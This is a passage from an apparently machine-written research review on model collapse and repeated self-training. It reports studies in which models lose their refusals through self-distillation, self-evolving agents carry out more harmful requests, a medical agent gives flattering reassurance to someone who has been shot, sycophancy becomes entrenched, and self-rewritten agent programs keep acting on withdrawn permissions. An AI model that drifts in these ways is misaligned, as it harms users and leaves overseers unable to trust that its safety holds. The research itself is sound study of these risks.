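Liu and Han also found the same seed pattern in the code that Kazdan and colleagues used. In one round of the published data for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, three quarters of the entries were copies of texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Nobody knows how much this repetition contributed to the collapse in the replacement loop. The broader finding about accumulation is more secure, because the earlier experiments and the mathematics also support it. The seed fault cannot explain the jackrabbits, because ordinary beam search makes no random choices.

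When each text had its own seed, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested changed only slowly. After three rounds, the perplexity of these models' texts (a measure of how hard they were for another model to predict) was about 1.3 to 2 times its starting level. Liu and Han compare this with the gradual loss of word variety that Yanzhu Guo and colleagues reported in 2024.

The other three models became incoherent. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, was producing strings of brackets and punctuation by the third round, but its variety score stayed near 1 because each string was different. Researchers therefore have to measure both coherence and variety.

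### Models that review their own code

When a model is trained repeatedly on its own output, selecting which outputs to train on can influence how the model changes, but the effect depends on who selects. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (June 2026), Song, Cai and Zhao compared several kinds of reviewer using four code-writing models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a reviewer chose 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those.

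Some reviewers were fixed rules. One accepted any program that compiled, meaning the computer could read it as valid code. Another rejected programs that were very short or repetitive. In other versions, the model scored its own programs and kept the top quarter. The score was based on either how predictable the program was to the model or how strongly the model favored the word "good" over "bad" when judging it.

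The table gives the percentage of correct solutions on a standard set of programming problems. For each kind of review, it shows the method with the best final score.

| Model | Start | Round 5, no review | Round 5, fixed rule | Round 5, self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
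| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got much worse with every kind of review. Self-review did best for three models on these problems, which doesn't fit well with the paper's argument for outside checks. But on a second set of problems, it did worse than no review for three of the four models.

Song and colleagues use a short proof to explain why self-review is weak. If every program the model is likely to write has the same chance of being accepted, the accepted programs are a random sample of the model's output, and the review changes nothing. A model that judges its own work can drift towards this point because the way it judges programs changes along with the way it writes them. In the clearest case, the scores a model gave its own programs rose while fewer of the programs were correct.

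The fixed rule, which checked that programs compiled, failed for a different reason. It was independent of the model, but it didn't check whether a program solved the problem. A program that should find the largest number in a list but returns the first one still compiles. In the fifth round, the rule raised the share of Qwen's accepted programs that passed an execution test from 33.4% to 89.8%, yet the model still solved far fewer problems than at the start.

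### Why checkable answers help

A better check would run each program on examples with known answers. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems, and let *a* be the chance that a reviewer accepts a correct solution and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is

0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*)

When 30% of a model's solutions are correct, a test that accepts all the correct ones and no wrong ones leaves a set that is 100% correct. If a reviewer instead accepts 90% of correct solutions and 45% of wrong ones, about 46% of the accepted solutions are correct. If the reviewer accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, 30% of the accepted solutions are correct, the same as before the review.

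With a good test, the model trains on better work than it usually produces, because the test adds information about which attempts were right. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, so a simple program can supply this information to a far more capable model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that an outside verifier, whether a person or a better model, can keep repeated training from causing collapse.

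Testing, like any form of selection, cannot supply solutions that the model never writes, and a test with gaps will accept some wrong ones. The accepted solutions may also use fewer and fewer methods, since most tests check only the final answer.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, published in July, provide an example with numbers. A model writes its own practice problems over several rounds:

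1. Find which skills the model is weak at from the problems it gets wrong.
2. Have the model write new problems that need those skills, with a setting that encourages unusual wording.
3. Have it answer each new problem several times, and keep problems where its plausible answers disagree to a moderate degree. These are neither too easy nor hopeless.
4. Have a stronger outside model, GPT-5 mini, check the answers and put them in a standard form.
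5. Add the results to all the earlier data, including the original human data, and retrain from the same starting model.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially scored 78.3% on a set of school mathematics problems. After five rounds of the researchers' method, it scored 81.1%, compared with 80.0% for a version trained only on the original human data. A simpler method, in which the model generated problems without targeting its weaknesses, reached 79.2%. When the researchers removed only the search for weak skills from their method, the score fell to 76.2%, below the initial score.

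A smaller Llama model kept improving for nine rounds, though by less each time. This is good evidence that repeated training on partly synthetic data need not damage a model. However, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 mini's checking passes on some of its own knowledge, so the loop was not closed and part of the gain is distillation from a stronger model.

Ordinary synthetic training also damaged Llama in an unusual way. The model got better at skills it already had, such as solving problems about money, and worse at its weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. Something similar could happen with advice. A chatbot that is good at encouragement but poor at disagreement might write more and more examples of encouragement for its own training.

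Another proposed remedy is to replace individual tokens in existing text instead of writing text from scratch, as Zhu, Cheng and colleagues suggest in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*. *Position* objects that Zhu, Cheng and colleagues' proof assumes the number of edits falls by a fixed proportion every round, while in their own experiment it fell only slightly. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, training with this method gave Llama almost exactly the same mathematics score as training on human data alone.

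### No answer key for kindness

A program can check a numerical answer against the correct one, but it has no such reference for advice. Suppose someone asks whether to tell their dying father that the family business has failed. One thoughtful person might recommend honesty, and another might ask what the father would want to know. The same reply could be good for one family and cruel to another, and its effects might not be clear for years.

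A program can check some parts of a good reply, such as whether a medical fact matches a reference or whether a reply about an overdose includes the right emergency number. But a model trained only to pass such checks could learn to add the number to a cold or dismissive reply, much as the code models could produce valid programs that didn't solve the problem.

The usual substitute is a judge, either a person or a model trained on people's choices. A judge of kindness has a *b* well above zero in the formula, because flattery and false reassurance resemble kindness. Repeated selection amplifies the judge's mistakes. If the same model writes and judges the replies, its idea of kindness may also drift along with its replies, a danger that Song and colleagues identified.

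Kind people could act as a check on the model, because training it would not automatically change their judgement. After every round, a group of them might judge a few hundred difficult replies without knowing which version wrote them. Including some replies from the first round would help show whether the group's own standards had moved. The judges would still disagree and make mistakes, but developers could compare their judgements with an automatic judge's scores to find out when the automatic judge had stopped working.

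### From small loops to frontier systems

Small experiments are good for finding causes because researchers can easily rerun the same loop with one change. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did this to separate the benefit of original data from the benefit of more data, and Liu and Han did it to trace a sudden loss of variety to a shared seed. A large developer that reused a shared seed or discarded its original data could have the same problems, since neither mistake depends on the model being small.

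These experiments are a poor guide to how quickly a frontier system would change. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, most had fewer than 8 billion, and most training loops ran for ten rounds or fewer. Evidence on the effect of size is mixed. In the TinyStories experiment, three rounds of replacement multiplied perplexity by about 1.9 in a model with 12 million parameters and by about 1.7 in one with 126 million. But *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* cites earlier work in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse.

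The training data is also very different. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama models, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third, while Shumailov and colleagues reused one small set of Wikipedia articles. Large developers also filter their data heavily, while most of the loops above did so little or not at all. *Position* calculates that, in the simplest model of word frequencies, a dataset the size of all public text would take trillions of generations to be reduced to one repeated word. Total collapse is therefore a remote concern, but a rare word or an unusual point of view can disappear in the first few rounds.

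Ordinary benchmarks would probably miss such a loss, since they mostly test common skills. A developer could look for it by setting aside a fixed collection of rare human writing, such as letters in a minority dialect or accounts by people with an uncommon illness, and measuring each new model's perplexity on it. If perplexity fell on ordinary text but rose on the rare writing, the newer model would be losing rare content.

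## Experiments on safety and bias under repeated self-training

A model that trains repeatedly on its own output can lose rare words, and its behavior can also get worse. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, models that had refused harmful requests became much more willing to help with them, even though the training started from safe answers or harmless tasks.

### A harmless cue

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, October 2026) describes the most surprising case. It uses self-distillation, much like the method Kleine Buening and colleagues used to learn from users' replies. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a short extra text, here a harmless cue, and the student is trained to answer the same way without it. The updated model then takes both roles in the next round.

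The researchers used 20 harmful requests, such as asking how to hack into someone's account. They ran the loop on two openly available 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and Qwen3. At the start, both models refused these requests or gave safe answers.

They then tested the models on 440 other unsafe requests. The original Phi-4 complied with 26% of them and the original Qwen3 with 31%. In training runs where the model could see the cue while it wrote, "Excellent" raised compliance to 94% for Phi-4 and 97% for Qwen3, and "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's to 89%. When the cue came only after the answer, "Excellent" raised compliance to between 47% and 57%, and the owl cue raised Qwen3's to 73%.

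A control cue, "Do not help with my request", lowered compliance or left it about the same. The other two cues did not make the original models less safe when shown to them without any training, so these cues were not disguised requests for help.

The trained models did about as well as before on school mathematics and on following instructions, so a developer who tested only those skills would not have noticed anything wrong.

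### Why the loop drifts

The most informative controls removed the repetition. In one, the teacher was always a frozen copy of the original model, and compliance did not rise. In another, the researchers fine-tuned the models on their own first, safe answers, and compliance fell slightly. The damage therefore depends on the teacher changing along with the student. In subliminal learning, by contrast, the teacher already has the trait it passes on.

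Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes how an answer begins and that the loop amplifies this change. The trained model differed from the original mostly in the first few tokens of its answers. Earlier research had found that safety training also mainly affects those tokens.

Suppose a model begins 99% of its answers to harmful requests with a standard refusal, and the cue raises the odds of any other opening by 20%. If the student fully catches up with the teacher each round and the cue's effect stays the same, other openings make up about 6% of answers after ten rounds, 49% after 25 and 94% after 40. With a frozen teacher, they never exceed about 1.2%. Other openings can still lead to a refusal, so the early rounds may look safe. This explanation fits the controls, but the researchers call it a hypothesis and do not know which cues will have the effect.

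If training went on long enough, the text broke down, and the model might just repeat the cue. The models became unsafe before this, while their writing was still fluent and before anything resembling model collapse. The researchers left out models whose text had broken down and reported each model at the point where a smaller test had found it most harmful. The figures therefore measure the models at their worst, and a developer who stopped training earlier or later might see less harm.

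Larger models changed more. Among Qwen3 models of six sizes, the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) became slightly safer, while the largest (32 billion) complied with harmful requests 64 percentage points more often. Small models had less room to get worse because they already complied more often. The researchers also think larger models react more strongly to a cue. Nobody has published the same test on a frontier model.

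### Friendly users who never object

In a more realistic version, another model, Qwen3 8B, played two kinds of friendly user, an enthusiastic learner and someone who valued practical usefulness, and wrote a new message for each request. The researchers told it to accept refusals and never press for an answer in either role.

In one set of runs, the user responded after each answer. When Qwen3 refused, the user might say they appreciated the clear and firm response. Compliance with unsafe requests still rose, from 31% to as much as 55%. In the other runs, the user spoke before the answer, saying they preferred clear explanations and welcomed refusals, and compliance rose to as much as 64%. On a second test, which measures how harmful a model's answers are, the score rose from about 11% to as much as 41%.

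This result may not carry over to conversations with kind people, who would sometimes criticize or correct the model. The simulated users' instructions included "Do not criticize, correct, or make demands", so they praised unsafe answers as warmly as refusals, and their feedback did nothing to counter the model's drift once it began.

A considerate person who read instructions for hurting someone would object, and that objection might move the model back toward safe answers. Real users could also have a worse effect than the simulated ones, since some would ask for the harmful answer again. The experiment shows that a friendly tone and approval of good answers don't protect a model in this kind of loop. No simulated user disapproved of a bad answer, so the experiment can't show what happens when kind people do.

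### How far the result extends

The researchers trained only on harmful requests in these runs. When they used randomly chosen harmless prompts instead, such as a question about the number of days in a leap year, the models did not become misaligned. But specially selected harmless prompts did cause misalignment, raising compliance to as much as 83%.

Mixing in ordinary harmless prompts did not reliably protect the models. With five harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, Phi-4's compliance still rose to 75% or 90%, depending on when the model saw the cue. Qwen3's rose to 72% in one version and fell to 14% in the other. Each figure comes from a single trained model.

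Logs of real conversations contain some harmful requests, so a developer who used this method on them would have reason to worry. But the share would usually be far below a quarter, and developers often add safety examples to their training, while these experiments added none. The results also cover only two model families. They are strong evidence that this loop can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, but they reveal little about how often that would happen in a large developer's training.

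### Bias in model-written biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin examined whether repeated training makes a model more prone to gender stereotypes.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a human one or by following three human examples. In some loops, the researchers kept training the same model on each new batch. In others, they restarted from the original model every round and trained it on the latest batch.

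To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies and had it choose between two professions for each, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they compared the model's accuracy for men and for women. The table gives the typical gap across professions in percentage points, with large gaps counting more heavily. After the first training on human biographies, the gap was 13.2 points and the model scored 42% on a general knowledge test.

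| Training after that | Largest gap | Gap in last round | Knowledge score in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 12.6 | 12.6 | 35% |
| Same model, continuing human openings | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32% |
| Same model, following examples | 18.8 | 13.5 | 25% |
| Restarted model, continuing human openings | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39% |
| Restarted model, following examples | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37% |

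The gap grew in every loop that used model-written text and stayed about the same with human text. In the one loop where it later shrank, the model was scoring at the level of guessing on the knowledge test and had become worse at recognizing professions, so the smaller gap is not much of an improvement.

Existing stereotypes often became stronger. After the first human training, the model recognized female nurses about 9 points more often than male ones. By the last round of the loop in the table's second row, the difference was 43 points. For attorneys, with paralegal as the alternative, the advantage for men grew from about 21 points to 49. However, the gap for interior designers ended smaller than it began.

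In the control, training only on human biographies lowered the knowledge score to 35% but didn't widen the gap. The restarted models kept higher scores, yet their gaps widened. A general loss of ability therefore doesn't explain the increase.

The claim that bias appears before other damage is less convincing. Proskurina and colleagues point out that perplexity kept improving as bias grew, but they measured it on each round's own training text. Model-written text tends to become easier to predict as it loses variety, so the drop in perplexity may itself be a symptom of collapse.

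Their other measures of bias also disagree. One compares the probabilities the model assigns to biographies of men and of women, and it changed almost as much with human text as with model-written text. In the loop that ended with a gap of 19.4 points, the model's preference for stereotyped sentences rose and fell without a clear trend, while a third measure doubled. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) followed gender bias through three generations of model-written instructions. Its measures also diverged, and it warns against relying on only one.

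Human text was also biased. The gap was 10.3 points before any of this training, and the first round on human biographies raised it to 13.2. Going back to human text kept the stereotypes from growing but did not remove them.

### Agents that learn from their own work

An agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks, often with software tools. Some agents improve by training their model on tasks they set themselves. Others leave the model unchanged and keep notes on past work, which they read before similar tasks.

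In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on coding problems they had invented themselves became less safe. In a 200-step run, safety declined gradually. An agent for operating computers stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided fraudulent websites.

Notes alone could have a similar effect. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and recording which strategies worked. When given those notes, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

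The notes can also teach an agent to please people in ways that harm them. In one constructed example, a medical agent's records showed that users had given good feedback when it reassured them and suggested deep breathing. When a user said they had been shot, the agent responded the same way. This resembles the problem with users' ratings, since the agent repeats whatever earned approval before, even when the situation has changed.

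*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents similar to the coding agent and ruled out instruction length as the reason they carried out more harmful requests. Length might have explained the coding agent's behavior, since longer instructions can make a model less careful. The agents in this study collected notes only from harmless tasks, such as using websites or doing chores in a simulated home. All seven models tested then carried out more harmful requests. In one web test, the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51% with the notes. When the researchers replaced the notes with general instructions of the same length, the share was 38%.

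The notes described how to complete tasks but almost never when to stop. GPT-4o behaved worse when it read more of them at once, even though each note was harmless. Adding notes about refusing harmful tasks made the agent safer, but it also completed fewer harmless tasks. An agent needs examples that show how to tell harmful tasks from harmless ones, and a large collection of successes or refusals may not provide them.

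### Isolation and its limits

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of decline is unavoidable when a group of agents improves itself without outside correction. They treat human values as an ideal pattern of outputs. If the agents learn only from each other, information about that pattern can never increase between rounds. Safe responses that become rare may also drop out of the training data, much as "thimble" did.

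The argument identifies a real danger but does not prove that safety always vanishes, because information that cannot increase could still stay the same. To show a decline, the proof assumes that some safe responses have already become rare and that training tends to weaken whatever is missing from the data.

The paper's experiment is also small. Over 20 rounds, agents based on Qwen3-8B became easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. In the version that retrained its models, the average harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. Truthfulness also fell. The experiment had no matching group that received human correction, so it cannot show how much of the change came from isolation.

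Self-training can even improve a badly behaved model. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave 108 models various faults, then tried seven methods that trained the models on their own outputs or made their answers more consistent. Broad misalignment and cheating on tasks usually decreased, but sycophancy usually increased. In the sycophancy test, a user might say that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, and the faulty model would agree, although the answer is 6.

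Africa and Mani suggest that training a model to agree with itself weakens fragile habits and strengthens stable ones. The refusals in Phi-4 and Qwen3 may have been fragile, since a small change in the opening words could undo them. If so, self-training weakens fragile good habits as readily as fragile bad ones. Nobody has tested that directly, and this study covered one round of training rather than many.

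### What each loop lacked

None of these loops had people judging the output during training. They differed in how much human-written text they used and in whether anything outside the loop held the system to a standard.

| Loop | Human-written text | Outside standard for safety or fairness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation with a harmless cue | None | None | Many more harmful answers |
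| The same with a frozen teacher | None | The original model | No increase |
| Model-written biographies | Openings or examples | None | Larger gap between men and women |
| Human biographies only | All of it | The original text | Gap about the same |
| Agents with notes from harmless work | Some of the tasks | None | More harmful requests carried out |

The result with the frozen teacher is the clearest evidence that a training loop can stay safe without any human-written answers. In the biographies, stereotypes grew even though the model was given a little human text in every round, either the opening of a real biography or three complete examples, and generated only the rest.

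A standard can also go out of date. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with agents that rewrote their own programs. In one example, a program checked whether a user had permission to do something. To save time, a new version stored the answer instead of checking again. It passed every test until the researchers added a rule that let someone else withdraw the permission, and then it kept acting on permission that had been withdrawn.

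The system had stored many versions of each program along with their old test scores. In 22 of 48 runs, it kept using an unsafe version because that version's old score was high, even though a correct one was already stored. When the researchers retested the stored programs under the new rule, all 48 runs used a correct program, but three were still unsafe on a separate set of tests.

Detecting a failure was not enough either, because one common rule left the current program running even if it and all its proposed replacements failed. Returning to an earlier version that passed the current tests, or stopping until a version passed, prevented this. With these safeguards, self-improvement still made the final programs more than 43% cheaper to run, not counting the cost of testing.

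A developer could protect a chatbot in much the same way, by testing each new version on harmful requests kept out of its training data and returning to an earlier version if it refuses fewer of them. This would have caught the rise in compliance that the mathematics scores did not show. The method would work less well for kindness, because there is no equally exact test for it.

Human judges could add most here, and it matters who they are. *The Alignment Game*, by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, models repeated training as an interaction between a company that filters a model's outputs and users with their own preferences. A frozen teacher cannot detect its own faults, and the original Qwen3 already complied with 31% of the unsafe requests. Kind people could notice such faults, if they were free to object and the training gave weight to their objections.

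## Measurements of the supply of human text, and what developers do

Repeated training on model-written text usually did the least damage when the training data kept some original human text. Developers get new human text mainly from the web and from people they pay, and the text from both sources now includes a lot of model output.

### How much of the web is model-written

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of AI writing in 490,000 English-language web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use as a source of training text. The researchers took 10,000 random pages from each of 49 snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully model-written), and counted every page that scored at least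 0.2.

In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages reached that score. Many of the rest were too old for a chatbot to have written them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

The 35% figure comes from a much smaller sample. Pew Research Center, which ran the study, says in its methodology that only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, so the figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages from July. Dated pages are also not typical of the web as a whole. However, an earlier study of newly published websites, using a different archive, also found 35%.

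Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT as AI-written, although people must have written nearly all pages from that period. It agreed with a commercial detector from the same company on 96% of 62,370 pages. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most pages are human-written, so two detectors that flagged pages at random, at the same rates as these two, would agree on about 90% of them.

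A detector also misses some model-written text. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of human pages and catches a share *s* of model-written ones, then

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If 10% of pages are flagged, *f* is 1% and *s* is 72.5%, the true share would be about 13%. The 72.5% is an estimate for Open Pangram from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). They applied a more elaborate correction to 5.1 million pages in many languages, using two detectors and letting the error rates vary with a page's language, length and type of site. They estimate that 24% of all pages in August 2026 contained model-written or model-edited text, as did 33% of English-only pages.

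The correction alone cannot explain why Visokay and colleagues' figure for English is so much higher than Pew's. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and set the detector to flag pages more readily. At that setting, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. The share of English pages with AI writing is therefore probably between a tenth and a third, depending on what counts as a page and how much editing counts as AI writing. Both studies include human writing that a model has edited, so neither measures how much text models composed themselves.

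In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) classified whole sites rather than single pages, looking for those whose prose is mostly model-written. In tests, their method almost never flagged sites where a model had only polished human text. By this measure, 20.9% of sites archived between January and July 2026 were mostly model-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. They describe this as a lower bound because the free detector they used misses text from the newest models.

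| Study | What it counted | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, with short pages left out | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, with short pages left out | 33% |
| He and Govindan | Sites with at least 15 pages of English prose | 21% |

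Visokay and colleagues estimate that the overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Earlier research they cite found that the share among newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The overall share can still rise because newer pages make up more of the web each year.

About 6% of pages on .edu and .gov sites contained model-written text, compared with 29.5% on .com sites. Nearly four fifths of the growth in such text came from sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses, local clubs and individuals. Developers can still find mostly human text on university and government sites, but those sites have few examples of how people talk to a grieving friend. Such examples are more likely to be on personal sites, where it is now harder to tell whether a person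 or a model wrote the text.

### Finding model text in a training corpus

Even a small error rate matters when a developer screens a large corpus. He and Govindan give the example of a web where 5% of sites are machine-written. A detector that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of human-written sites will flag about 60 of every 1,000 sites, and about ten of those will be human-written. He and Govindan cut the false alarm rate to 0.12% by combining scores from 15 pages on each site.

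Their detector, Binoculars, relies on models' tendency to choose predictable words. It divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions for the same text are to another model. This corrects for subjects that are hard to predict whoever writes about them. But people also write text that is very predictable to models. One of the human sites Binoculars misclassified hosts the Bible, which appears often in training data.

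Detectors also make more errors on some kinds of human writing. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human text in a standard test. At that setting, it flagged 28.5% of real web pages from before 2022 that combined English and another language. It caught only 36% of model-written text in languages other than English. A developer who deleted every flagged page could lose many genuine bilingual pages, some of the rare human content the filter was meant to protect, and still keep most of the model-written text in languages other than English.

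Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose checking whole batches of text before training. Their method, published in September, works as follows:

1. Collect a reference sample of text from before chatbots were common.
2. Measure three things in the sample and in the new batch: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly phrases become rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is.
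3. Calculate how far the batch is from the sample, allowing for normal variation.
4. Flag the batch if the distance is greater than clean text would usually produce.
5. Remove the most suspicious parts until the rest passes.

If the three measurements were unrelated in normal text, the distance would be

√(*z*₁² + *z*₂² + *z*₃²)

where each *z* is the number of standard deviations between the batch and the reference sample. A batch that differed by 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations would have a distance of 3. The full formula also adjusts for measurements that tend to rise and fall together, so that it does not count the same evidence twice.

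Choosing the cutoff is the difficult part. Myakala and colleagues aimed to flag 5% of clean batches. When they set the cutoff using the same 15 documents that defined normal text, they flagged 21% of clean encyclopedia, legal and medical text. Using 100 separate clean documents instead lowered the rate to between 4% and 7%. Most of this supposedly human text came from templates, so results might differ for real contracts and medical notes.

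The method is also slow. Comparing the three models' predictions took between 3,700 and 7,000 hours per billion tokens on one processor core. At that rate, one core would need roughly 6,000 to 12,000 years to process the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 models. Graphics processors would be much faster, and running the models only on borderline batches saved about 62%.

It is still unclear whether the screening helps. In a very small test with 70% synthetic training data, the model learned the intended facts about as well without screening as with it. Removing three quarters of the data made the model forget two of the facts, because the screening had started to delete genuine text. The test used only eight invented facts and text that had not been through repeated generations. It shows that deleting too much is a risk, but not that screening can prevent model collapse.

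### When people hand in model-written text

Hiring people to write doesn't guarantee that they will write the text themselves. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 for each summary of a medical abstract. They trained a classifier to recognize ChatGPT's summaries and recorded the workers' keystrokes. They estimated that 33–46% of the summaries came from a model. Every summary that the classifier flagged at its strictest setting contained at least some pasted text.

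Later estimates of AI use vary widely with where researchers recruit. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted answers. They flagged 8% of people who took the basic survey on the research platform Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. They flagged nobody in a Prolific group they had asked not to use AI. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste made the answers worse. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who used a model, so these figures are estimates, but a few misjudged answers could not explain the difference between the platforms.

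Model-written answers also get into research datasets without anyone noticing. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from online workers. Of these 100, 44 had seen answers they believed a model wrote, and six of the 44 had kept such answers in their data without labelling them or treating them differently. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to help fill in this survey.

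AI companies have the same problem. In September, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors improving OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and check them for AI use, according to *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

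A project that recruited kind people would need similar checks, because someone who worries about hurting a stranger's feelings may well ask a chatbot to help with the wording. If they read the result carefully and agree with it, the reply may still express their values. But it would add less variety than a reply they wrote themselves, and it could carry habits of the model that they didn't notice.

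### Similar answers from different models

Using several models as teachers adds less variety if the models give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 language models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. Most of the answers fell into two groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver.

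Detectors provide indirect evidence that models also share habits of style. He and Govindan tested their method on sites written by eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, and it missed about 1.5% of the sites. The Binoculars detector needs no examples from a particular model, so these models must have some statistical patterns in common. The patterns may be changing, since free detectors do worse on the newest models.

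Some of these habits are visible across the web. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes appear about twice as often as in 2023, and that the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" has nearly tripled. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite studies in which people wrote texts more similar in wording and content when a model helped them.

Sameness in model-written text matters more for advice than for punctuation. Suppose a developer has five models answer someone whose brother keeps borrowing money to gamble. If all five suggest a gentle refusal and a helpline, 10,000 training examples written by them may contain only that one idea. A person might instead describe paying off a brother's debts and regretting it, and another might explain that in their family a refusal would end the relationship. A model trained without such answers could come to treat the usual advice as the only reasonable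 advice.

Schaffelder and Gatt found with a large Llama model that mixing teacher models can make a student model's wording more varied. They did not measure opinions, and varied wording can still express the same few opinions.

### What developers report doing

Large developers combine human text with several kinds of model-written text. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters built mainly for coding, reasoning and work with software tools. Reflection first trained Beam on 23.8 trillion curated tokens, including web pages, code and scientific documents. It then trained the model on data whose correctness could be verified, and after that used reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks.

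Those attempts are model-written training text, and the last stage is a form of self-training with selection. Reflection found that the model's abilities kept improving with more of this training, with no sign of levelling off. We would expect this from the experiments with checkable answers.

Reflection also trained separate expert models and merged them by distillation, in which a student model wrote text and the expert models, acting as teachers, judged it token by token. Tang and colleagues found that hidden preferences passed to the student more consistently this way than through text written by a teacher, so the teachers are worth testing for unwanted traits before distillation. People and automated systems attacked the finished model to look for faults. It refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

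Some developers have models rewrite existing human text. Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes having a model restate passages in different styles, with an automatic check that the meaning stayed the same. On a test of factual questions, a model trained once on ten different versions of each passage scored 28.9%, compared with 23.8% for one trained ten times on the original. The rewriting made the facts easier to learn but did not add new ones. To teach values, Anthropic goes further and has Claude write new documents and conversations based on its constitution.

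Developers also pay for expertise. AFP (2025) reported that Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI, offered $30 to $50 an hour to experts in subjects such as biology and the Malay language. Another Scale AI subsidiary, Remotasks, paid around one US cent for tasks that could take hours, which gives workers a strong reason to let a chatbot do them. Some writers are hired to check material rather than write it. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalist whom Meta recruited to check the quality of AI-generated videos and prompts, and who felt the job used no journalism skills.

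Ordinary users supply text too. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that people read real ChatGPT prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to help improve OpenAI's models. These prompts probably describe people's troubles much more honestly than a hired writer would. But collecting sincere conversations can conflict with users' privacy, even when the aim is to make a model more considerate.

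Books printed before chatbots existed are a source of human-written text. According to a June 2025 copyright ruling by the US federal judge William Alsup, Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often secondhand, and had them cut from their bindings and scanned. Alsup ruled that this was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Old books preserve rare words and unfashionable opinions, but they contain cruelty as well as kindness and do not cover recent events.

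### Whether released models show collapse

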